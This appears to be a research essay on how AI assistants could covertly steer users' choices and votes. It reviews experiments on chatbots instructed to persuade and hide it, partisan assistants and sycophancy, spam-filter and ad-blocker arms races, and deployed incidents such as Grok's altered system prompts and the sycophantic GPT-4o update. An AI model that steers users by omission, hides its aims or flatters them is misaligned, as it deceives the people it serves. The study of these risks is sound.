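The assistant has several advantages over a leaflet. It has information about Ana's rent and her worries. She consults it while she is making up her mind, whereas a leaflet arrives whenever volunteers reach her street. It can mislead her without making false statements by leaving out facts. The mayor's campaign can't answer it because nobody else sees the conversation. Ana also consults it again the next day. An old friend has most of these advantages too, but advises only a few people, while one company's assistant may advise half the city.

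Researchers have tested some of these advantages more thoroughly than others. The evidence is good for assistants that steer people at the moment of a choice, including by neglecting the alternatives. Several studies varied how much information the assistant had about its user, and the effects were mostly small. A few followed people for days or longer, but their assistants did not steer anyone towards a particular choice. None of these studies compared private conversations with ones that other people could read, so they can't show how much privacy adds to an assistant's influence.

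### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration, in a shopping experiment. In it, 2,012 e-book readers in the US picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive the one they picked. The software chose at random one in five of the books it showed them to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

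| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

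Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the score is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias received a score of zero.

Choosing at random would have given about 20%, so neither good placement nor replacing the search page with a chatbot made much difference. The large effect came from telling the chatbot to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

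Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting, so the hard part was becoming suspicious. When instructed to hide its aim, the chatbot sold fewer sponsored books, but only 14.6% of people noticed a bias. A company could therefore accept fewer sales to lower its risk of getting caught.

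The chatbot praised sponsored books almost every time and wrote about 67 more words on each of them than on the others. It rarely invented anything. It often attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two tactics predicted its success better than anything it did to promote the sponsored ones. This is a correlation, because the researchers let the chatbot choose its own tactics.

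An advisor could treat Ana's question about her rent the same way. It might explain the challenger's plan in three warm paragraphs and give the mayor's plan one flat sentence and a caveat about cost. A fact-checker would find no errors, and Ana couldn't tell from the answer what it had left out about the mayor's plan.

An important limit of the experiment is that the books were close substitutes. The chatbot's search tool returned the five best matches for a request, and the sponsored book was picked at random from those five, so it probably suited the reader about as well as the others. This may also explain the results when participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred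 the dollar, so their conviction wasn't very strong. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

So a chatbot can easily sway a choice between options that a person finds nearly equal, such as an undecided voter's choice between two candidates. The small shifts that chatbots produced in the 2024 American presidential race suggest that committed voters would be much harder to sway.

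### Why the labels did little

People in the labelled group knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and they saw the word "Sponsored" beside those books throughout. They chose a sponsored book only 5.7 percentage points less often than people without labels, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't apply them to what the chatbot said. The labels marked individual books, but much of the steering was in the lukewarm descriptions of books without labels. The chatbot also kept using the same tactics, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Consistent with this explanation, when the researchers later revealed the steering, people who had seen the labels gave up their books as often as people who had not, so they seem to have learned something new.

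The labels look less effective than the four-sentence warning that Orchinik and Rand tested, but the two results may be compatible. Persuasion added about 34 points compared with only showing sponsored books first, and the labels removed 5.7 of those points, or 17%. Allowing for chance, the true share removed could be anywhere from nothing to a little over a third. That range includes the lower estimate for the warning, about a quarter, but not the higher one, about half. The labelled group also took part about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so timing could explain some or all of the small difference between them.

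### Advice that people act on weeks later

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The figure was 77.7% when the chatbot had personal information about them and 73.6% when it did not. People were about as likely to follow advice that was consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse as advice that wasn't.

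The 75.6% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. In a comparison group that talked about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following some advice, so discussing a personal problem added only about 16 percentage points. The figures are self-reported, too, so someone who already meant to exercise more could count a walk as following the chatbot's advice.

The chatbot in this trial had no hidden goal, and a filter removed harmful suggestions before anyone saw them, so the trial doesn't show that a biased advisor could get three quarters of its users to follow biased advice. But it does suggest that users would start with a lot of trust in such an advisor. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* describes a survey in which 67% of respondents said they trusted chatbots for health information.

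However, trust doesn't always turn into influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to an AI advisor, a human advisor or nobody. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human, but donations did not differ between the three groups. An AI did raise donations in the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. The results probably differ because a fundraiser pushes everyone in the same direction, while an advisor may encourage one person to give more and another to give less. The bookshop results fit this explanation, because the chatbot had a large effect only when it was instructed to persuade. Who sets the advisor's goal seems to matter most.

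### Partisan assistants

Some of the first experiments on opinionated assistants, including one by Jakesch and colleagues in 2023, used tools that suggest how to finish a writer's sentence. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of such experiments as mixed, with some showing an influence on the writer and others not. By 2024, Potter and colleagues had studied whether conversations with language models could change people's political views.

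Fisher and colleagues randomly assigned 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to talk with a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants weren't told which version they had. In one task, they played a city mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the assistant their budget, discussed it and then revised it.

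Democrats who used the conservative assistant cut education's share of the money by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal assistant raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Both groups moved away from their party's usual priorities after an average of about five messages.

The other task was closer to Ana's question about her rent. Participants asked the assistant about political topics that few people know well, and about 80% began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine. The biased assistants generally moved opinions here too. But on policies that liberals usually support, including multifamily housing, the liberal assistant had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had already moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. This could mean that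 the neutral assistant was biased, or that people liked these policies better once they understood them. A voter would find it hard to tell which explanation is right, so she can't simply use a "neutral" assistant to measure how biased another one is.

The partisan assistants would also be hard for an AI guard to catch. In the budget task, Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the biased and neutral assistants in how often they used particular persuasion techniques. They differed in which aspects of the budget they emphasised. The conservative assistant talked more about safety and what the country owes its veterans, and the liberal one talked more about fairness. A guard that looks for manipulative techniques would therefore have flagged the neutral assistant about as often as the partisan ones.

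The experiment used an old model and measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. In newer and larger experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots also moved voters in both political directions, but people knew the chatbots were trying to persuade them.

### Whether noticing the bias helps

Pointing out an assistant's bias may not be enough to shield people from it. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that participants resisted the bias once they noticed it. About 54% of participants with a biased assistant said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, and they had moved as far in its direction as the participants who hadn't noticed.

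This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Guessing alone could have produced a figure close to 54%, so some of the people counted as noticing may only have guessed. People who got the most heavy-handed answers were also probably the most likely to notice, which could hide some benefit of noticing. The labelled bookshop gives firmer evidence because the researchers told people about the promotion, and most still chose a sponsored book.

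Knowing about AI may help a little. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted their opinions less on one type of topic, and two of the budget comparisons showed weaker signs of the same effect. Fisher and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for later research, since they could not assign knowledge at random and few participants claimed to have it. In the advice-following trial, however, people with more experience of chatbots were slightly more likely to follow the advice, though people can use chatbots every day without learning how they go wrong.

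### Advisors that people catch out

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the more hopeful idea that people stop listening to an advisor that has misled them. Students each discussed five difficult two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, with an AI. On the first four, the AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others.

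In the third experiment, the fifth question was one each student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI then argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded to give up the correct answer.

| | AI was right four times | AI was wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

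People discounted a bad advisor only when they saw the correct answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as one that had been right four times. A discussion with the AI also persuaded far more students than a one-line hint.

Feedback also had a drawback. The AI with a perfect record talked two thirds of the students out of a correct answer when they could confirm that record, compared with 38% when they couldn't. A manipulator could exploit this by being accurate about everything Ana can check, such as the opening hours of her polling station, and slanting only what she can't, such as the answer to her question about the housing plans.

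The students noticed the AI's mistakes. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, those with an AI that was always wrong rated it 5.6 out of 7 for how often it said incorrect things. It still persuaded 61% of them on the last question, which they had been unsure about. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. The difference matters a great deal, because a merely incompetent advisor would favour the challenger on some questions and the mayor on others, so its errors would partly cancel out, while a disloyal advisor would favour the same candidate every time.

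Knowing the subject protected students best. On the first question, which was always one they felt sure about, the AI changed the minds of 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, across the first two experiments. On questions they were unsure about, it was no more persuasive when it was right. Ana could probably catch her advisor in a false claim about her own street, but it could mislead her more easily about the city's finances.

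### Day after day

Each of these experiments took place in a single sitting, but Ana talks to her chatbot most evenings. Burtell and Woodside, Barnes and others have suggested that such regular conversation could make an AI companion unusually influential. The longest studies give limited support to the idea that influence grows with use.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Between the first day and the last, participants' ratings of how close they felt to the chatbot rose by about 0.6 points, and their willingness to take its advice rose by about 0.3. They also came to see it as more competent and useful. The changes are small, and the chatbot may not have caused all of them, since the study had no comparison group without a chatbot and the topic changed every day.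 The analysis also left out people who quit early, who may have liked the chatbot less.

Personalisation made little difference to most of these ratings. On the first day, people resisted advice more when it came from chatbots told to personalise their answers. However, the rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In the short run, memory may do more to give an advisor personal details it can use later than to make it persuasive.

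An earlier trial led by Hannah Rose Kirk, who also worked on the advice-following trial, had a similar result. According to Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, a chatbot with access to previous conversations was no more engaging than one without and had no effect on people's social and emotional health. But people were more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI's influence grew only when students could see that it had been right. In the first conversation, an AI that was always right persuaded 80% of the students it disagreed with when they got feedback, and in the fourth it persuaded 95%. Students without feedback trusted the AI from the first conversation, and about as much in the fourth. Ana rarely finds out whether political advice was right, so her trust may start high and stay there. If so, daily use may be dangerous simply because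 it gives a biased advisor many more chances to steer her.

Daily use could also reduce other people's influence on the user. By the end of the five days, people with the non-personalised chatbot or the one with a memory felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice than before. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI about a year apart, reports that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The study is observational, so the result may partly reflect that people with less company are more likely to keep using a chatbot. But if the effect is real, Ana's chatbot could gain influence over her vote without becoming more persuasive, because she would be talking to fewer people who might disagree with it.

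Ana's companion chatbot would try to change her mind over weeks, but none of these studies followed people for that long with an advisor that was trying to change their minds.

### Asking a second advisor

Rival advisors could expose each other's bias. The experiments on debate give this some support, but they always included an opponent. Ana would have to decide to consult a rival advisor, and she has little reason to when her own advisor's answer seems fine.

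Suppose her advisor slants two of its answers during election week, and she checks one answer in ten, at random, with an advisor from another company. She has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of checking at least one of the slanted answers. Even then, she could miss the slant if she asked only whether the answer was true, because the second advisor might well say yes. She would learn more by asking it to compare the two housing plans from scratch and looking for what the first answer had left out.

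Competition could still protect Ana without any effort from her. If 100 people received the same two slanted answers and each checked as often as she does, at least one person would almost certainly check a slanted answer and could warn the rest. This works best when the advisor gives everyone the same slant. If it tailors its answers to each person, anyone who finds something odd has only an anecdote, and researchers would have to compare answers across many test accounts to find a pattern.

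The second advisor must also be independent of the first. In the bookshop, models from five different companies all promoted whatever they were instructed to, so switching to another company's model doesn't help if the same sponsor has paid for both. Two openly partisan advisors, one from each campaign, might serve Ana better than two that claim to be neutral but share a hidden sponsor.

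## What spam filters, ad blockers and re-ranked feeds show

Nobody tried to get past the AI guards in the three trials. Spammers have been trying to get past email filters since the late 1990s, and ad blockers became mainstream about 15 years ago. The history of both tools shows how a defence can fare when its opponents keep adapting.

### The contest over email

Spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% by the mid-2000s. Early filters counted how often each word appeared in spam and in wanted mail, so words such as "free" and "money" made a new message more likely to be classified as spam. Microsoft trained one of its first filters on mail that 20 people had sorted by hand, then left it unchanged for months.

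Spammers adapted once enough people had filters. They avoided suspicious words, added harmless ones, or split words like "free" with code that didn't show on the screen. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Microsoft's Hotmail service disguised single letters, but this was easy to detect, and spammers had dropped it by 2004. Splitting words was harder to detect, and it rose from 7% of spam to 15% over the same period. Spammers also opened their own Hotmail accounts and sent themselves test messages until one got through, so the private testing described earlier is an old method.

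Filter makers responded by learning faster. By the mid-2000s, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good mail. It needed fresh labels because spammers could adapt to a new filtering technique within a week, even if it had worked well on years of old mail.

Spam filters have also had bad periods. In March 2013, Virus Bulletin (2013), an independent tester of security products, found that nine of 19 filters missed at least twice the share of spam they had missed before. More than half missed at least 10% of a set of phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to get passwords or money.

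The latest results are much better. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes Virus Bulletin's May 2026 test, which sent each product 97,781 spam emails and 1,177 legitimate ones over 16 days.

| Product | Spam caught | Phishing caught | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine certified products | 99.4% to 99.99% | 99.5% to 99.99% | 0 |
| Rspamd Premium | 93.0% | 94.1% | 2 |
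| Rspamd, open-source version | 68.0% | 54.8% | 39 |

With these error rates, a filter would make far fewer mistakes in the month when Ana received 20 manipulative messages and 980 honest ones. A filter that blocks none of 1,177 legitimate emails could still have a true false alarm rate of about 0.25%. Even at that rate, it would block two or three of her honest messages and nearly all the manipulative ones, so about 89% of its blocks would be right, compared with 27% for her imaginary shield.

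However, half of the companies in the test kept their results private, and companies with poor results had more reason to do so. The test also included only 53 newsletters, probably the closest thing in it to campaign mail, and one certified product blocked two of them. Google's own figure for Gmail's catch rate is similar, at more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware (*Email scams surge over the holiday*).

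Language models have given both scammers and spam filters new tools. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) had a model make old phishing emails sound routine by greeting recipients properly and removing deadlines, urgency and sums of money. Every filter they tested, including Gmail's, was less accurate on the reworded emails. Google, meanwhile, trained a language model on phishing, malware and spam. According to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024), the model helps Gmail block 20% more spam and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day as before.

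### Why email defenders did well

A large email provider sees the same attack arrive in many inboxes. If a few hundred people report a message, the provider can block it for everyone else and retrain its filter on the reports. Gmail gets many such reports because it has more than 2.5 billion users.

A private AI that keeps Ana's messages on her phone would lose most of this advantage, because it would see only her copy of each message and learn only from her reactions. The anonymous feedback that Schroeder and colleagues propose would recover some of it, but some reports could be false. Sending every conversation to a central server would recover more, but a company would then hold the political conversations of millions of voters.

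A filter can perform well while running on the user's own machine. Two of the nine certified products in the Virus Bulletin test ran locally, and both caught more than 99.9% of spam. Their makers presumably send them updates based on many customers' mail. A personal AI could receive such updates too, but someone would still need to collect examples of manipulation from real conversations.

Email filters also check the sender. A provider can block an address that has sent spam before, even if the new message looks innocent. Authentication lets the provider check that a message comes from the domain it names. After Google began requiring some form of authentication, the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

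Authentication shows where a message came from but not whether it is deceptive. When one early standard came out, spammers adopted it faster than legitimate senders did. One phishing email in the 2026 test was a genuine notification from Jira, a widely used business service, and passed the authentication check. The attacker had added a false threat to suspend the recipient's web address. Răileanu and Luca describe other attacks that hid the harmful link in an attached document, so the email itself contained almost nothing suspicious.

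Ana's companion chatbot has a similar advantage, because she knows which app she is talking to and has trusted it for months. Checking the sender would not reveal the problem, which is what the chatbot has started to tell her.

Providers can also make spam harder to send. Since February 2024, anyone who sends at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them and make it easy to unsubscribe. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* announced stricter enforcement from November 2025, including permanent rejection of some messages. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's estimate that users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. Valimail sells authentication services, so it stands to gain from the rules.

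Spam makes little money per message, so filters can make many schemes unprofitable. If a filter blocks 99.9% of messages, a spammer has to send 1,000 times as many to reach the same number of inboxes. Rao and Reiley's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants who hired them took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion.

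This would deter a political persuader less. A campaign doesn't need to make a profit, and a foreign government may be willing to spend heavily on a close election. An attacker targeting Ana in particular needs only one message to get through. Her personal AI also can't impose rules on senders. Only a provider with many users can do that, because no campaign would change its systems for one voter.

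Rao and Reiley also note that economies of scale in spam prevention helped concentrate email among a few providers. The market for AI shields could become concentrated too, because the company with the most users would have the most data and probably the best shield. Voters would then get better protection from ordinary attackers, but they would depend more on the honesty of a few companies.

### Ad blockers and the adverts that escape them

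An ad blocker uses lists of the web addresses that serve adverts and descriptions of the parts of a page where adverts appear. It stops the browser from contacting those addresses and hides those parts, without having to assess whether the adverts are honest.

Publishers can get around ad blockers' lists by serving adverts from the same address as their articles, or by publishing paid articles that look like the rest of the site. Some sites also check whether an advert has loaded and turn away visitors whose browser blocked it. Blockers try to hide from these checks. The Firefox Add-ons listing for *AdOff*, a small blocker, describes it as "invisible to anti-adblock".

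Browser makers can restrict blockers too. Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, changed the rules for extensions in its Chrome browser with a standard called Manifest V3. Blockers could previously inspect each request and use their own code to decide whether to stop it. Now they mostly give Chrome a limited set of rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking. Google says this improves security, privacy and speed, but the change also makes it harder for blockers to respond to new kinds of advert. An AI shield that runs as a browser extension would depend just as much on what the browser's maker lets it inspect.

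The blockers survived, and Chromeboard, a directory of Chrome extensions, lists more than 21 million users for uBlock Origin Lite and more than 17 million for AdGuard. Over a billion people block adverts in some way, according to TechRadar's *The AI industry is about to relearn every lesson*, whose author leads communications for two ad blockers and so has a reason to favour a high estimate. Even if the estimate is right, most internet users don't have a blocker, although many blockers are free and can be installed in a minute.

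In "Computing Counsel", filters end advertising, but the real contest between publishers and users has led to what the TechRadar article describes as a rough settlement. Publishers label paid content and use ad formats that many users tolerate, and users keep some control over what they see. Both sides still try to get around each other.

The contest resumed in 2026, when OpenAI started showing adverts in some versions of ChatGPT. Firefox Add-ons listed a ChatGPT ad blocker in January, before the adverts appeared. Existing blockers added ChatGPT's adverts to their lists, and TechRadar reports that users responded within hours or days. The specialised blockers still had few users. One of them, Chromeboard's *Adblock For Chatgpt*, claimed to cover nine AI services but had 25 users.

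DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reports that another extension, "ChatGPT Ad Blocker", copied pages from its users' ChatGPT conversations, including what they had typed, and sent them to a private channel on the chat service Discord. Its ad-blocking function was switched off. It also downloaded new settings every hour, so its developer could have changed what it did without telling anyone. The Chrome Web Store's *ChatGPT Ad Blocker* page listed 17 users for an extension of that name, which described itself as "privacy-friendly". Few people were exposed, but a widely used AI shield with the same access could expose millions.

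These extensions work only on ChatGPT's website in a browser. People who use the phone app or never install a blocker are unprotected. The extensions also miss any advertising that a company puts into the wording of an answer, because it has no separate address to block or box to hide. The TechRadar article cites University of Michigan research in which people often failed to notice such adverts. To remove one, a shield would have to work out which sentences somebody had paid for and then rewrite the answer.

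### Re-ranking a feed without the platform's help

A browser extension can also reorder what people see. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built one that re-ranked posts on X without the company's cooperation. They used it to test whether hostile political posts make people feel colder towards the other party.

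An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains the method. When a participant opened X, the extension sent the feed to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post with four or more counted as hostile. The extension then showed the reordered feed after a delay of about three seconds.

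The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 American presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. After three days with everyone's feed unchanged, the extension spent seven days moving hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others. Two control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 points warmer than their control group did (plausible range 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated it 2.48 points colder than theirs did (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but the researchers found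 no such difference in the survey after the experiment.

These effects are small and imprecise, and the researchers measured them only one day after the experiment. Still, they came from altering the feeds people already used, and the researchers detected no drop in time spent on X or in likes and reposts. A platform could therefore offer this kind of filter without obviously losing business, and users might keep it on.

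On one of the two recruitment sites, only 1,753 of the 4,293 people who started the screening installed the extension and reached X, mainly because many were using phones or unsupported browsers. Participants also needed feeds with at least 5% political content, and they received $20 for finishing. The study can't show what would happen among people who see little politics or who have to find and install such a tool themselves.

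When asked whether the extension had affected their experience, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed nothing. That helps the experiment, because people who don't notice a change are less likely to give the answers they think researchers want. But it is worrying if somebody else controls the filter, since the same software made one group warmer towards their opponents and another group colder. It cut exposure by 91% in the first group and raised it by only 23% in the second. A filter may therefore need fewer changes to do harm than to do good, though the ranges are too wide to be sure.

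Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that concerns about censorship led the team not to remove any posts. Participants could still find the hostile posts by scrolling far enough. But a post that most people never reach is nearly as hidden as a deleted one, and some of the hostile posts may have been accurate. An angry post about a candidate who took bribes could have several of the eight features and still contain information voters need.

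### From unwanted mail to unwelcome arguments

Lessons from email filtering apply best to political messages that resemble spam. The text with the wrong polling address contains a claim that a shield can check, and it probably comes from a number with no history of honest messages. The forty accounts in Ana's neighbourhood group also resemble a spam campaign, because they post the same message and may share a source. A large platform that pools reports from many users could well catch most attacks like these, although the attackers would adapt.

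Spam also has a recognisable aim. A phishing email has to get its reader to click a link, open a file or reveal a password, however a language model words it. The filter can therefore check where the link leads. An argument about the mayor doesn't need a link, because Ana only has to read it for it to affect her.

Spam filters can also rely on broad agreement about what spam is. Nearly everyone who receives a fake bank email would report it, whatever their politics. But reports about political messages would partly depend on which side has more supporters. Suppose 60% of the city's voters support the mayor and 40% support the challenger, and one in ten people reports any leaflet from the side they oppose. The challenger's leaflet gets reports from 6% of voters and the mayor's from 4%. A filter that blocks anything reported by more than 5% would remove only the challenger's leaflet, even if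 the two were equally honest.

Ad blockers avoid this problem because they block adverts regardless of their content. A voter could use the same rule to block all paid political advertising, which would treat both candidates alike. She would lose the honest adverts along with the misleading ones, and the rule would hurt a little-known challenger more than a mayor whom the news covers every day. It also wouldn't block the companion chatbot's remarks about the candidates, because they aren't labelled as advertising.

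## How deployed assistants have misled or steered their users

Ana's companion chatbot is imaginary, but assistants with millions of users have already misled or steered people. In some cases, the assistant's owner had changed its instructions. In others, nobody at the company had noticed how training or web searches were affecting the answers.

### Instructions from the owner

The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X. Users can tag Grok under a post to ask whether it is true, so many treat Grok as a fact-checker. Like other assistants, Grok is given a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company, before it replies. Rewording the prompt is much quicker and cheaper than retraining the model. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes several incidents that followed changes to Grok's prompt.

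| 2025 | What Grok did | How it came to light | How long it lasted | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Users asked Grok to show its reasoning, which revealed the instruction | Unknown; xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out | An employee thought the change would help |
| May | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and animals | The replies were public, and a New York Times reporter documented them | A few hours | An "unauthorized modification" of the prompt |
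| July | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | The replies were public, and users shared screenshots | 16 hours | An update that brought back old instructions |

In May 2025, a user asked Grok how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered briefly and then turned to South Africa, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). In a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI said that a change to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to the company, whoever made the change had bypassed the review process for prompts. Many suspected Musk because he had accused South African leaders of pushing for genocide of white people,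 but the public evidence doesn't show who made the change or why.

The July incident has competing explanations. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) links it to a new instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI instead blamed older lines in Grok's instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, for making it echo extremists. The company says it found these lines by experimenting with the instructions. This is a sensible method, but outsiders could not repeat the test on the full system.

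People caught these failures quickly because Grok's replies were public and bizarre. If someone added a line about the mayor to the system prompt of Ana's companion chatbot, its effects would appear only in private conversations, and each user might see nothing stranger than one unkind remark.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But xAI did not have full control over the answers. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage from the Times in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

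A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk complained publicly and said he would "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing its system prompts. This lets outsiders find a blatant instruction, but a company can also change a model's behaviour through training. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April 2025 in which Grok still gave softened answers about Musk and Trump. By then xAI had removed the February instruction, and it said the prompt had not changed since.

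Auditors also lose access to old models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question. On the same question, Grok 4.3 took one for 34% of strongly liberal users, and it was also more likely than Grok 3 to answer conservatives. Grok 4.3 still adapted its stance to conservative users but no longer did so for liberal ones. The data cannot show whether anyone at xAI intended these changes, and auditors can no longer run further tests on Grok 3.

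### An update trained on approval

An assistant can also become worse for its users when its owner is trying to please them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

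OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several things, such as whether they are correct and whether users like them, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training can produce an assistant that flatters users even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an honest answer that disagrees with the user scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer scores higher overall, 7.2 to 6.6, if quality counts for 80% of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6, if quality and approval count equally.

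OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old model, which took about a day. The sycophantic version was in use for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, but neither statement estimates how many of them received bad advice or acted on it.

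OpenAI's checks had failed before the launch. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Its published specification for model behaviour already had a section on avoiding sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out in Fortune (2025). If the maker of Ana's advisor promised loyalty in a similar document, she would learn what the maker intends, but not how the advisor behaves.

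A much larger sample suggests that user approval is a poor guide more generally. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, most of them from the AI company Anthropic, used automated classifiers to examine about 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude. They looked for what they called disempowerment patterns, which are conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

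The classifiers found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and of distorted actions in one in 6,000. These rates are low, but an assistant that holds 10 million conversations a day would have about 7,700 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Users tended to rate conversations with potential for disempowerment more favourably than others, so training on user ratings could make the problem worse.

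The researchers usually could not see what people did after the conversation, so they measured the potential for harm. Many users had also invited the influence by asking the assistant what to do or who was in the right. The study covered one company's product and did not look specifically for political steering, so it could easily have missed a chatbot like Ana's, which makes an ordinary-looking remark about a candidate every few evenings.

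### Adverts next to the answers

Commercial pressure creates a more open conflict of interest. OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test adverts in the unpaid version of ChatGPT. It promised to label adverts and keep them separate from answers, not to let them influence the answers, and not to sell users' data to advertisers. It also said it would not show adverts near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

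The promise to keep adverts out of the answers matters most, because the bookshop chatbot tested by Salvi and colleagues had a large effect only when instructed to persuade.

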